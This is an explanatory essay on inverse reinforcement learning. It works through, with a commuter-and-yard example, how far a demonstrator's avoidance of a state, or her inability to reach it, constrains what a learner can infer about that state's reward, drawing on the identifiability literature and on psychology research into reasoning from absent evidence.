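# What a demonstrator's avoidance of a state reveals about its value

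## Demonstrations, rewards and noisily rational choice

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. Suppose a system watches a woman walk to work every weekday in order to learn her preferences. The shortest route crosses a yard, but in months of recorded walks she has always gone round by the street. The system has to decide what the yard is worth to her. She may dislike it, or the gate may be locked, or the ground may be so muddy that the short way takes longer, or she may never have noticed that the yard leads anywhere. She may even cross it at weekends, when nobody is recording. All of these possibilities fit the recorded walks, but only some of them make the yard a bad place to be.

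The woman is called the demonstrator, and the system that watches her is called the learner. The yard is an unvisited state, which is a situation that appears nowhere in the record. Such states matter because the learner will usually use what it learns. A robot that takes over her errands may reach the yard's gate and have to decide whether to go in.

### A walk as a decision process

Most work on the subject describes the demonstrator with a Markov decision process, a model of someone making a sequence of choices. A *state* is a situation the world can be in, such as the demonstrator being at home or in the yard. An *action* is something the demonstrator can do in a state, and a *transition* is the resulting move to the next state. Transitions may involve chance, so the model gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities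 depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

Value comes from the *reward*, a number the model assigns to a state, to an action in a state, or to a transition. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Many models also make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

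The walk to work has five states: home, yard, first street, second street and office. At home the woman has two actions. She can cut across, which takes her to the yard and then the office, or go round, which takes her along the first street, then the second, then to the office. Every walk is counted as three steps, so if she cuts across she spends the third step at the office. Each street has a reward of −1 and the office a reward of 0, so going round has a return of −2. The return of cutting across equals the yard's reward, since the two steps at the office add nothing. If the yard's reward is −1, the same as a street's, cutting across is better by 1. If it is −5, going round is better by 3. The two routes tie at −2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second street contributes only −0.9, so the return of going round rises to −1.9, and going round is better only if the yard's reward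 is below −1.9.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner is given the rewards and looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Here the learner has the policy, or a sample of it, but not the rewards.

### Where the inverse problem came from

According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing an optimal policy, and economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s. Russell (1998) brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, one of his motives was to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to write down by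 hand. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Economists who study revealed preference also infer wants from choices. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), current work on eliciting preferences mostly concerns single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of them. This complicates the yard example, because when the woman turns towards the street she is choosing a whole route, and her turn reflects everything along it.

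A learner can copy a demonstrator in states the demonstrator has visited, but the argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer better to new states. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known case in which a learner inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and a remotely controlled helicopter then learned advanced manoeuvres from the inferred reward function. They add that when the learner's surroundings contain new states, the reward function "simply needs to be extended" to them. This understates how hard it is to extend the function to a state that the demonstrator never entered.

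### The Boltzmann-rational model

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator always takes a best route. But if the woman goes round on two hundred mornings and absent-mindedly cuts across once, this assumption implies that the two routes are exactly equally good. One slip therefore cancels the apparent evidence from the other mornings that she prefers going round.

The standard repair is to suppose that the demonstrator is *Boltzmann-rational*: better options are likelier, and no available option has probability zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, with

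P(trajectory) = exp(β × return of the trajectory) / Σ exp(β × return of each available trajectory).

The constant β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every route is equally likely, whatever the rewards. As β grows, probability concentrates on the routes with the highest return, and in the limit only those routes keep any probability, as with a perfect optimiser. In between, a route whose return is 3 lower than another's is exp(3β) times less likely. The table gives the chance that the woman cuts across on a given morning, for two possible rewards of the yard, without discounting.

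| β | Yard's reward is −1 | Yard's reward is −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

The second form of the model applies the same rule one action at a time. It needs a number for how good an action is once its consequences are in view, and this is the soft Q-value. Cao and colleagues set it out through a pair of equations, which in terms of β read:

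Q(s, a) = reward of a in s + γ × expected V(next state)

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a)), summing over the actions available in s.

The probability of action a in state s is then exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))). V is "soft" because it is a smoothed maximum. It is at least as large as the best Q-value in the state, and it exceeds that value by at most log(number of actions)/β. A state with several good ways forward is therefore worth a little more than a state with one. (Some versions, including one that Jeon and colleagues mention, use the ordinary optimal Q-value instead.)

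The two forms agree when transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of the probabilities of its actions, each of which is exp(β × (reward + V(next state) − V(present state))). Every intermediate V cancels in the product, leaving exp(β × return) divided by a constant that depends only on the starting state.

The trajectory and action forms give different predictions when outcomes depend on chance. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the trajectory form then implies risk-seeking. Suppose that the far gate of the yard is open on half of all mornings, that crossing has a return of −1 when it is open and −9 when it is shut, and that the walker cannot tell in advance. Crossing is worth −5 on average, against −2 for the street. At β = 1 the action form gives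 her a 4.7% chance of trying the yard. The trajectory form, with each trajectory also weighted by its chance, gives 58%, because the lucky crossings dominate the sum, as though she could influence whether the gate is open. If a learner used this form on a woman who never crosses, it would assign her behaviour a very low probability, and would have to infer that the yard is worse than it is to explain it. The action form is therefore safer when outcomes depend on chance.

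To learn from a demonstration, the system uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the observed choices. It begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies each by the probability that the candidate gives to the observed choices, and rescales. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps the whole resulting distribution. The more widely used method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, produces a single reward function. Gleave and Toyer prefer it because, when they wrote, methods of the maximum-entropy family had handled continuous control of simulated bodies, while the Bayesian version had worked only in fairly simple environments, such as small ones with finitely many states. The drawback is that a single reward function must assign some value to an unvisited state such as the yard, even where a distribution could show that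 its reward is still very uncertain.

There are at least two justifications for using this formula to model human error. One is practical, because a noisy model can accommodate any set of demonstrations, including those that contain mistakes. Another comes from Jeon and colleagues, who consider an agent whose choices are, on average, within some margin ε of the best. They show that the maximum-entropy distribution for such an agent, which is the one that assumes the least beyond that margin, is the Boltzmann distribution. A wider margin means a lower β.

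Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent makes no mistakes. Each option has an ordinary reward plus a private shock that the observer cannot see, such as a letter the agent has to post that morning. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models, suitably normalised, yield the same distribution over observed trajectories, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. A low β may therefore mean that a walker is careless or that she has many reasons the observer cannot see.

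None of this is evidence that any particular person errs in this pattern. The formula assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer as they give up more reward, and that the demonstrator was choosing among every option in the sum. Jeon and colleagues call the second assumption risky because the learner never sees the set of options and may get it wrong. The assumption is false if the sum includes a yard the demonstrator never noticed.

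### What behaviour leaves open

Even a perfect record of behaviour would not determine the rewards. A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy and treated as the key issue. The extreme case is the function that gives zero to everything, under which no policy is better than any other. To choose among these functions, they picked the one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. For avoidance, this favours rewards under which whatever the demonstrator avoided was much worse. The noisy model deals with the zero function less arbitrarily. If nothing mattered to the woman, she would cross the yard on about half of her mornings, and she does not.

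Other ambiguities survive the noise. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing that anyone could observe: add 5 to each state in the example and both routes gain 15 over the three steps. (The routes must have equal length for this to hold, which is why the example counts the step at the desk. If the walk ended at the office door, a bonus for every step would favour the longer way.)

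Doubling all rewards does not change a perfect optimiser's behaviour, but it does change a Boltzmann-rational walker's. With the yard at −5 and β = 1, the reward gap between the routes grows from 3 to 6, and her chance of crossing falls from 4.7% to about 0.25%. Halving β then brings it back to 4.7%. A learner can therefore infer at most the product of β and the rewards from her walks, and must get β from another source to find the size of the rewards.

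Potential shaping is the least obvious of the three. It assigns each state an arbitrary number, its potential, and adds to the reward of every transition γ times the potential of the state entered, minus the potential of the state left. Along any trajectory these additions cancel except at the two ends, so routes with the same start and finish keep their order. If the yard has a potential of −100, every other state has 0, and there is no discounting, the reward for stepping into the yard becomes −105 instead of −5, and the reward for stepping out becomes 100. Crossing still has a return of −5, so the woman walks exactly as before. If rewards can be rewritten this way, her behavior can't show whether the yard is terrible or merely unpleasant, though a learner can rule out this rewriting by requiring a state's reward to be the same wherever the walker came from. Cao and colleagues show that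 in a fixed environment this freedom amounts to one arbitrary number per state.

Constant shifts and potential shaping do not change the best policy, so they are harmless to a learner that only needs to act well. Gleave and Toyer point to a more troublesome difference between reward functions, which does change the best policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never show. The difficulty arises even in the simplest step of the inference, estimating how often a demonstrator takes an action in a state. The learner divides the number of times she took the action there by the number of times she was there. She never entered the yard, so the estimate for the yard is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

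Her walks carry some information about the yard itself, because its reward affects how likely she is to go round, but they may not distinguish between different rewards inside the gate. Suppose the yard has two ways out, one past some beehives and one over a flowerbed. One reward function gives the hives a penalty of 8 and the flowerbed a penalty of 1, and another swaps the two. The yard's value from her front door is the same in both cases, so the two functions give every walk along the street the same probability, at any β and for any number of mornings. A robot that found itself in the yard would leave over the flowerbed under the first function and past the hives under the second.

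## How zero visits count as evidence

The woman's walks along the street cannot establish what is inside the gate, but they are evidence about the yard as a whole. The strength of that evidence depends on how often she would have crossed the yard if it were harmless. This is easy to calculate in a smaller example.

### One plain route and one through X

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly makes the same trip and has two routes. The plain route has a return of 0. The other passes through a state X with reward x but has a detour penalty c, for example for a few extra minutes or a toll, so its return is x − c.

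Set β to 1 and use the trajectory form of the noisy model, which *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the common models of an expert. The plain route then gets a weight of e⁰ = 1 and the route through X a weight of e^(x − c), so the chance p that the demonstrator passes through X on one trip is

p = e^(x − c) / (1 + e^(x − c)) = 1 / (1 + e^(c − x)).

When x equals c, the two routes are equally good and p is one half. The same formula applies to the walk to work. Cutting across the yard saves the woman two streets, so her detour cost is −2. If the yard has a reward of −5, then x − c = −3 and p = 4.7%, as before.

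Now suppose she makes N trips and never passes through X. If the trips are independent, the probability of this record is

(1 − p)^N = 1 / (1 + e^(x − c))^N.

As a function of x, this expression is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and observing zero visits can affect the learner's beliefs only through it.

### A ceiling and no floor

The table gives the likelihood of ten trips without a visit, for a detour cost of 0.

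| Reward of X | Chance of passing through X on one trip | Chance of ten trips without a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | about 6 in 10 billion |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 27% | 4.4% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 62% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 93.5% |
| −10 | 0.005% | 99.95% |
| −1,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 100%, to hundreds of decimal places |

The likelihood falls as x rises, so avoidance is evidence against high values. If X had a reward of 2, ten trips that all missed it would be very unlikely, so a learner that sees them can nearly rule out that value.

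More trips lower the ceiling. *Missing data as data* recommends finding it with Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "rule of three", which gives the interval from 0 to 3/n as a 95% confidence interval for the rate of an event that has not occurred in n reports. (The 3 is there because (1 − p)ⁿ drops to about 5% when p is 3/n.) After 30 trips without a visit, p is at most about 10%. Since p/(1 − p) equals e^(x − c), x is at least 2.2 below c. After 300 trips x is at least 4.6 below c, and after 3,000 trips 6.9. Each tenfold increase in trips lowers the ceiling by about 2.3. The woman's detour cost is −2, so 300 mornings on the street put the yard's reward below about −6.6, on a scale where a street is −1.

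In the bottom rows of the table, by contrast, the reward of X changes a hundredfold, from −10 to −1,000, but the likelihood changes by less than 0.05%. Suppose a learner starts by giving equal probability to rewards of 0, −10 and −1,000. After ten trips without a visit, it gives them probabilities of 0.05%, 49.96% and 49.99%. It has learned that X is not neutral but almost nothing about which of the two negative rewards is right. It would need about 66,000 trips without a visit to favour −1,000 over −10 by 20 to 1.

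The same flatness causes a problem for maximum-likelihood estimation of the reward. Lowering x always raises the likelihood a little, so the likelihood has no maximum, and the estimate falls towards minus infinity unless a prior or some other constraint stops it. A flat prior over all real numbers does not help, because the likelihood stays close to 1 as x falls, which makes the total probability infinite.

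Under the Boltzmann model, more trips without a visit gradually lower the upper bound on x, but only because the model assumes that larger mistakes are rarer. A learner should trust that result only as far as it trusts the assumption. *Walking the Values* also lists a model in which the expert behaves rationally except for sparse deviations. In a simple version, the demonstrator takes the better route on nine trips out of ten and picks one of the two at random on the tenth. She then passes through X on 95% of trips if x is above c, and on 5% if x is below c, however far below. Ten trips without a visit have a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion in the first case and 60% in the second. This puts a sharp upper bound on x at c, which further trips cannot lower. The lack of a lower bound depends on a much weaker assumption, since it holds in any model where making a state worse never makes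 a visit more likely.

### How much a visit was expected

The formulas for p and for the likelihood contain x and c only as the difference x − c. A neutral state behind a detour that costs 5 and a state with a reward of −5 on a route that costs nothing extra produce exactly the same behaviour. A learner that knows c, perhaps from a map and a fair idea of how she values her time, can turn its ceiling on x − c into a ceiling on x. Without c it has no ceiling on x at all. (It also needs β, as it did for the walk to work.)

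The detour cost c also controls how fast evidence accumulates. Suppose X is either neutral, with x = 0, or terrible, with a reward so low that zero visits are practically certain. With c = 0, a neutral X would attract the demonstrator on half of her trips, so ten trips without a visit are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely if X is terrible. With c = 5, a neutral X would attract her on only 0.67% of trips, so the same ten trips are only about 1.07 times as likely if X is terrible, which is very weak evidence. To reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, the learner needs 5 trips without a visit when c = 0 and 447 when c = 5.

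If X were neutral, the demonstrator would visit it on 0.67% of trips, or about 3.0 times in 447 trips. When the probability p of a visit on each trip is small, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for zero visits in N trips is very nearly Np, the expected number of visits. Since e³ is about 20, zero visits when three were expected favor avoidance over neutrality by about 20 to 1, whether the learner expected those visits over four hundred trips or forty thousand. Constraint inference, which looks for states that a demonstrator may not or cannot enter, also compares expected visits with actual visits.

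People sometimes forget the rule's converse. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on the site Read the Sequences, takes a case from Robyn Dawes's *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*. At a congressional hearing in San Francisco in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to Earl Warren, later governor of California, that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage or espionage. Warren replied that this lack was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But sabotage would surely have made him more suspicious too, and its presence and absence cannot both be evidence of a threat. A prior probability is the average of the probabilities one would hold after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. If one observation would raise it, the other must lower it, though perhaps by very little.

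For the same reason, a learner that treats zero visits as evidence against X must treat a visit as evidence in its favour, and a visit can be much stronger evidence. With c = 0, a single trip through X is about 11,000 times as likely if X is neutral as if its reward is −10, so one visit outweighs thirteen trips that don't pass through X.

### The bear tracks and the missing beer

This conflicts with the familiar motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, repeated it in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the motto is false in most cases where people use it.

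If tracks in the snow are evidence that a bear has recently been to a cabin, they are more likely when a bear has been there than when none has. In either case, the probabilities of finding tracks and finding none add up to 1, so finding none is more likely when no bear has been there. Finding no tracks therefore lowers the probability of a bear for anyone who wasn't already certain whether one had been there. Similarly, if a visit to X is evidence that X is harmless, a record without visits lowers the probability that X is harmless.

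Stephens attaches two conditions to his conclusion. Someone must have looked at the snow, because otherwise the chance of seeing tracks is about zero whether or not a bear came. Likewise, a lack of reported side effects is not evidence that a drug is safe if nobody has studied them. The reasoner must also use everything else they know. In his example, a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, so bare snow is equally likely with or without a bear and is not evidence either way. A locked gate has the same effect on the woman's record, which would show no visits to the yard however pleasant it was.

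An older analysis, which Stephens credits to Douglas Walton, treats such arguments as deductions. If there had been a bear, I would have seen tracks; I have seen none; so there was no bear. Sherlock Holmes reasons this way about the dog that did not bark. In the example, a demonstrator who never errs would take the route through X on every trip if x were above c, so a single trip by the plain route proves that x is not above c. If she sometimes errs, the trip is only evidence, and a likelihood ratio measures its strength. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reached a similar conclusion about the textbook fallacy of accepting a claim because nobody has disproved it. They argue that the standard examples are inductive arguments that are weak rather than unsound.

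Stephens concedes that his argument shows only in which direction an absence should move one's beliefs, not how far. He notes that the philosopher Elliott Sober applied the probabilistic approach to debates about fossils in 2009. If an intermediate species was very unlikely to leave a fossil that someone later found, the failure to find one barely counts against its having existed, just as ten trips barely count against X when the detour penalty is 5. Defenders of the motto could reasonably retreat to the claim that absence of evidence is often *negligible* evidence of absence. The noisy model can be used to calculate how far beliefs should move, but only by assuming a value for p.

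Psychologists have asked whether people weigh absences in this way. *When something is missing* (Hsu, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with a group of pub-goers who drink both dark and light beer, except for one who drinks only light. No single evening reveals the exception, because ordering a light beer also fits the general rule. An observer has to notice the repeated absence of dark beer. If regulars order dark beer half of the time, ten light beers in a row multiply the odds that this person never drinks it by about 1,000, but if regulars order dark beer once in 150 pints, ten light beers are almost no evidence.

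Hsu, Horng and colleagues tested this dependence on expectation in two experiments, reported in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017). Someone who notices that an event has not occurred can conclude either that it is possible but has not happened yet, or that it never happens. The experimenters varied how strongly people should expect the absence. A Bayesian reasoner should treat a less probable absence as stronger evidence, and people's judgements about whether an absence was a coincidence or a real pattern were consistent with a simple Bayesian model. This supports the rule as a description of how people interpret absences. It has no bearing on whether the people a learner watches choose with Boltzmann probabilities, which the value of p depends on.

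To draw a conclusion from an absence, a reasoner also has to know that the thing would have been noticeable. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with an overpowering smell. He smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, but then sniffs a mandarin to check that his nose is working. A learner can make a similar check by looking at other states that it knows are harmless and that have detour costs similar to X's. If the demonstrator wanders through those states about as often as the formula predicts, the learner has some reason to trust its p for X. If she never wanders through any of them, her avoidance of X is little evidence that X is harmful.

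People's inferences also depend on how they think someone chose the facts in front of them. Earlier work had found that people who are told that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain become more confident that Bach's does too when they also learn that Metallica's does not. This is odd if negative facts can only weaken a generalisation. *How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern in three experiments using invented discoveries like these, the first with 175 students, and traces it to people's assumptions about how the facts were chosen.

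For example, suppose that six of ten pieces of music elicit the waves on one hypothesis, and only two do on another. If someone picks a piece at random and reports whether it elicits the waves, learning that Metallica's does not rules out every hypothesis that includes Metallica and leaves the odds between the others unchanged. But if a speaker sets out to name a piece that does not elicit the waves, she chooses among four on the first hypothesis and eight on the second. She is twice as likely to name Metallica's if the first is true, so her example favours the broader generalisation. In the third experiment, the effect disappeared when participants believed that the observations came at random from the environment, but remained when they believed that a helpful teacher had chosen them.

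The negative facts in these experiments were explicit statements, so they correspond only loosely to a state that nobody visits. But the formula (1 − p)^N applies to a demonstrator who is only trying to get to work. If the woman knows that a robot is learning from her and chooses her route to teach it, she may keep to the street because she expects the robot to draw a conclusion. The calculation then needs a model of how she teaches as well as how she walks.

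### When a thousand trips are one decision

The exponent N should be questioned more often than it is, because it counts each trip as separate evidence, which is right only if each trip is an independent choice. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the usual assumption that trajectories are independent given the rewards and transitions, so the likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their individual likelihoods. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the expert's individual actions are independent given the optimal Q-values.

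The walks are assumed to be independent only given the woman's rewards and the layout of the streets. An observer who doesn't know her rewards but has seen her take the street five times will expect a sixth, because the five walks are evidence of what she likes. Habit would break the assumption by tying one walk to the next. Suppose she considered both routes on her first day in the job, chose the street, and has walked that way without thinking ever since. With c = 0, a thousand independent commutes would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times likelier if the yard were terrible than if it were neutral. Her thousand habitual commutes would be only twice as likely, because if she found the two routes equally good, she had an even chance of choosing the street on the first day, and the other 999 walks followed from that choice.

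Most people presumably lie between these extremes, and a simple model covers the range. On each trip after the first, the demonstrator chooses afresh with probability r and otherwise repeats her last choice. She avoids X on the first trip with probability 1 − p. If she has avoided X so far, she avoids it on each later trip with probability 1 − rp, because she visits only if she chooses afresh and picks X. The likelihood of zero visits in N trips is therefore (1 − p)(1 − rp)^(N − 1). The table shows how much evidence a thousand trips provide when c = 0.

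| Chance of choosing afresh on a trip (r) | How many times likelier the record is if X is terrible than if it is neutral |
|---|---|
| 1 (every trip is a new choice) | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 0.1 | about 4 × 10²² |
| 0.01 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | about 3.3 |
| 0 (one decision, repeated) | 2 |

If someone reconsiders her route on one working day in a hundred, or two or three times a year, a thousand trips still provide respectable evidence, but far less than they would if each choice of route were independent. A learner that assumes independence will be overconfident by a factor of about 10²⁹⁸.

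A learner could estimate r, the probability that the demonstrator chooses afresh instead of repeating her last choice, by watching her choose between two options it knows to be equally good, such as the left and right pavements of a quiet street. About half of her fresh choices will match her previous one, so she switches sides with probability r/2. If she switches five times in a thousand walks, r is about 0.01. This estimate depends on the two options being equally good to her. A woman who always keeps to the left may have a strong habit or may dislike something on the right, and her record alone cannot distinguish the two.

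Lasting reasons cause the same problem as habit, even if the demonstrator decides afresh every morning. In the economists' version of the noisy model, her trips are independent if the private shocks are new each day. But if she chooses a street because she likes a bakery there, and the learner's model omits the bakery, every walk shares one shock, and the thousand walks again provide only as much evidence as one.

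A single decision can still be strong evidence if the demonstrator made it carefully. With c = 0, a careless choice of the plain route (β = 1) is 8.4 times more likely if X is terrible than if X has a reward of 2. For a careful choice (β = 5), the ratio is about 22,000. So the learner would do better to consider how many decisions she made, and how carefully, than to count the days it watched her.

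Watching a thousand different people make the trip once each removes the problem of individual habit, but their choices may still not be independent. They may all be following one another, or a signpost that someone put up years ago, so the thousand trips may reflect only one decision, by a person who is not in the record.

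## States the demonstrator could not reach

If someone has locked the gate to the yard, the woman has only one way to work. In the notation of the example with a plain route and a route through X, p is 0 for every value of x, so the likelihood of N trips without a visit is (1 − 0)^N = 1 for every x. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every candidate reward by the same number, so the learner's belief stays at its prior. A learner that began by giving the yard a 20% chance of being terrible still gives it 20% after ten thousand mornings.

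Often the learner does not know whether the gate is locked. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the gate is locked, whatever the yard is like, and the detour cost is 0. If the yard is neutral, the probability of ten trips without a visit is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 10%. If the yard is terrible, the probability is almost 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9.9, whereas it would be about 1,000 for a learner certain that the gate was open. More trips hardly help, because the ratio cannot exceed 10. In general, if the learner gives probability q to the state being out of reach, the ratio cannot exceed 1/q, so avoidance is strong evidence only when the learner has established that the demonstrator could have reached the state.

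The lock may itself be evidence, since people tend to lock up dangerous places. But it is evidence of the judgement of whoever fitted it, and the woman's walks don't add to that evidence.

### No path, no time, no ability, no reason

A state is reachable if some sequence of the demonstrator's available actions leads to it with positive probability in the time given. A courtyard walled on every side is unreachable because no path leads to it. A learner with a map can find such states by listing every state that some action could lead to from home, then every state that some action could lead to from those, and so on until the list stops growing. Any state not on the list is unreachable.

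A state can also be unreachable because the path to it is too long. If a greenhouse is four steps from home and each recorded walk has three steps, no walk can include the greenhouse, though the woman might go there on a Sunday. The learner usually has to set the walk length when it sets up its model. If the length is too short, the learner will treat places she could have visited as unreachable, and if it is too long, the learner will include opportunities she never had.

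Some states are reachable for the learner but not for the demonstrator. A robot that can climb a two-metre wall could enter the courtyard, but the woman could not. The learner must therefore sum over the trajectories available to her, not those available to itself. Otherwise, with a detour cost of 0, it would conclude from ten mornings that the courtyard is terrible rather than neutral, by about 1,000 to 1, when those mornings are no evidence either way. This mistake is easy to make if the robot learns about its surroundings by exploring them itself. It also matters more than the others, because the robot may later go over the wall.

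Finally, a path may exist that a perfect optimiser never takes. The demonstrator's behaviour still depends on the reward, unlike when a gate is locked. A single trip by the plain route rules out every value of x above the detour cost c and leaves the relative probabilities of the values below c unchanged.

The table shows how ten mornings on the street change the beliefs of a learner that starts by giving equal probability to three possible rewards for the yard. The reward for the detour is −2, as in the walk to work.

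| Situation | Reward is 0 | Reward is −10 | Reward is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path, too little time, or beyond her abilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Open gate, perfect optimiser | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Open gate, Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 | about 3 in 10 billion | 49.9% | 50.1% |

### What a noisy demonstrator reveals in the limit

A policy's support is the set of states it visits with positive probability. A perfect optimiser's support depends on her rewards. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every available action with positive probability, so her support contains every reachable state. Her rewards affect how often she enters the yard, but only the gate, her abilities and the time she has can keep her out altogether.

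This makes it possible to prove what a learner could find out with unlimited data. Cao and colleagues assume that from any state, some sequence of actions leads with positive probability to any other. A demonstrator who goes on for long enough then takes every action in every state again and again. The learner can estimate her whole policy by counting, and no longer has to divide zero by zero. Even so, the policy leaves one number per state open, as with potential shaping. Whatever numbers v(s) someone picks, exactly one reward function will produce the observed policy with those numbers as its soft values:

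reward of a in s = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s.

With n states and k actions in each, the learner has to find n × k rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards. If the demonstrator cannot reach one of the states, the learner never sees her choose there and loses another k − 1 numbers. For example, if she cannot reach a yard with two exits, the learner loses one number and cannot tell whether she prefers the beehives or the flowerbed.

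Cao and colleagues show that a learner can identify the rewards up to one constant if it also observes a second policy, from an agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor, or in a world where actions have sufficiently different effects. Watching the woman during roadworks might provide this second policy. But the theorem assumes both policies are known in every state, so it doesn't help with a yard whose gate stays locked throughout.

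They also treat walks of limited length, like the walk to work, assuming that a state's reward does not change with time. They prove that the learner can then identify the rewards up to a constant only if the demonstrator could be in any state after some common number of steps. They first observe that actions in an inaccessible state give no information because nobody sees them. They also consider a state that the demonstrator leaves at once and never returns to. Adding a bonus to such a state affects every trajectory equally and so changes no decision. For example, the woman's home appears in every recorded walk, but the walks put no limit on its reward because she never has the option of starting anywhere else.

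*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) starts with deterministic worlds, where the ratio between the frequencies of two trajectories gives the exact difference between their returns. With enough data, a learner can therefore recover the returns of all trajectories from the same start, up to a constant. To get from trajectories to single states, it also has to solve a system of linear equations. Each trajectory gives one equation, which sets its return equal to the sum of each state-action pair's reward times the number of times the trajectory passes through that pair. Two walks to work give two equations, which is too few for five states. A state that no trajectory can enter has a coefficient of zero in every equation, so the equations allow any reward for it.

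Even when the demonstrator can reach every state, its trajectories may vary too little for a learner to identify the rewards. Suppose a mouse lives on a chessboard and must move to a neighbouring square at every step. It alternates between black and white squares, so adding 5 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 5 from every white one changes the return of all walks from the same start by the same amount. No number of walks could reveal the change. If the mouse may also stand still, the learner can identify the rewards up to a constant, given long enough walks. Kim and colleagues prove that, in worlds where a path connects any two state-action pairs, the condition for identifying rewards this way is that the demonstrator could be at any of these pairs after some fixed number of steps. One action that leaves the demonstrator where it is suffices, so they advise a neuroscientist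 who uses a maze with cheese, scents and traps to infer what mice want to let the mice stay put.

Their counterexample for worlds governed by chance concerns states that the demonstrator reaches all the time. Suppose that every action leads to a random next state, and that one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent visits this state as often as any other, but it cannot make visits more likely, so it behaves as if all rewards were equal. Similarly, if it rains on one morning in five, the woman will often walk in the rain, but her choice of route on wet mornings will not show whether she likes rain unless the routes differ in shelter. If all the recorded mornings were dry, they would give no evidence about rain either. The learner gets evidence about x only if p, the chance of a visit, changes with x. A locked gate is the extreme case, with p fixed at 0, but a constant p of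 20% is just as uninformative.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the most general version of these results, for worlds that may have infinitely many states. They show that, when the starting distribution and the effects of actions are fixed, two reward functions lead a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator to produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes on events that have probability zero. They also show that the same events have probability zero under every reward function they consider, so what remains hidden depends on the world and not on what the demonstrator wants. If the gate to the yard is locked, for example, her behavior is equally compatible with a reward of −5 for the yard and a reward of −5 million.

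They assume that rewards are bounded. Without this assumption, a demonstrator could face an infinitely large penalty for entering the yard. She would then avoid it with certainty, and an observer could not tell whether she was forbidden to enter or blocked by a wall.

Their main theorem shows that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But the error measure counts each direction in the space of weights according to how much it affects behaviour. A weight that matters only in unreachable states counts for zero, so its estimate can be arbitrarily wrong without increasing the measured error. The guarantee is sound for imitating the demonstrator in the same world, but it does not cover a robot that uses the same weights on the other side of the wall.

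A learner can avoid the ambiguity by choosing one reward function by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard choice among the functions that fit the expert's policy, though, as the paper notes, this does not rule out the others. It requires a fitting function to match the expert only in the states that the expert's policy visits in the long run, and it measures errors with the same weighting. The standard function is therefore unique only on those states.

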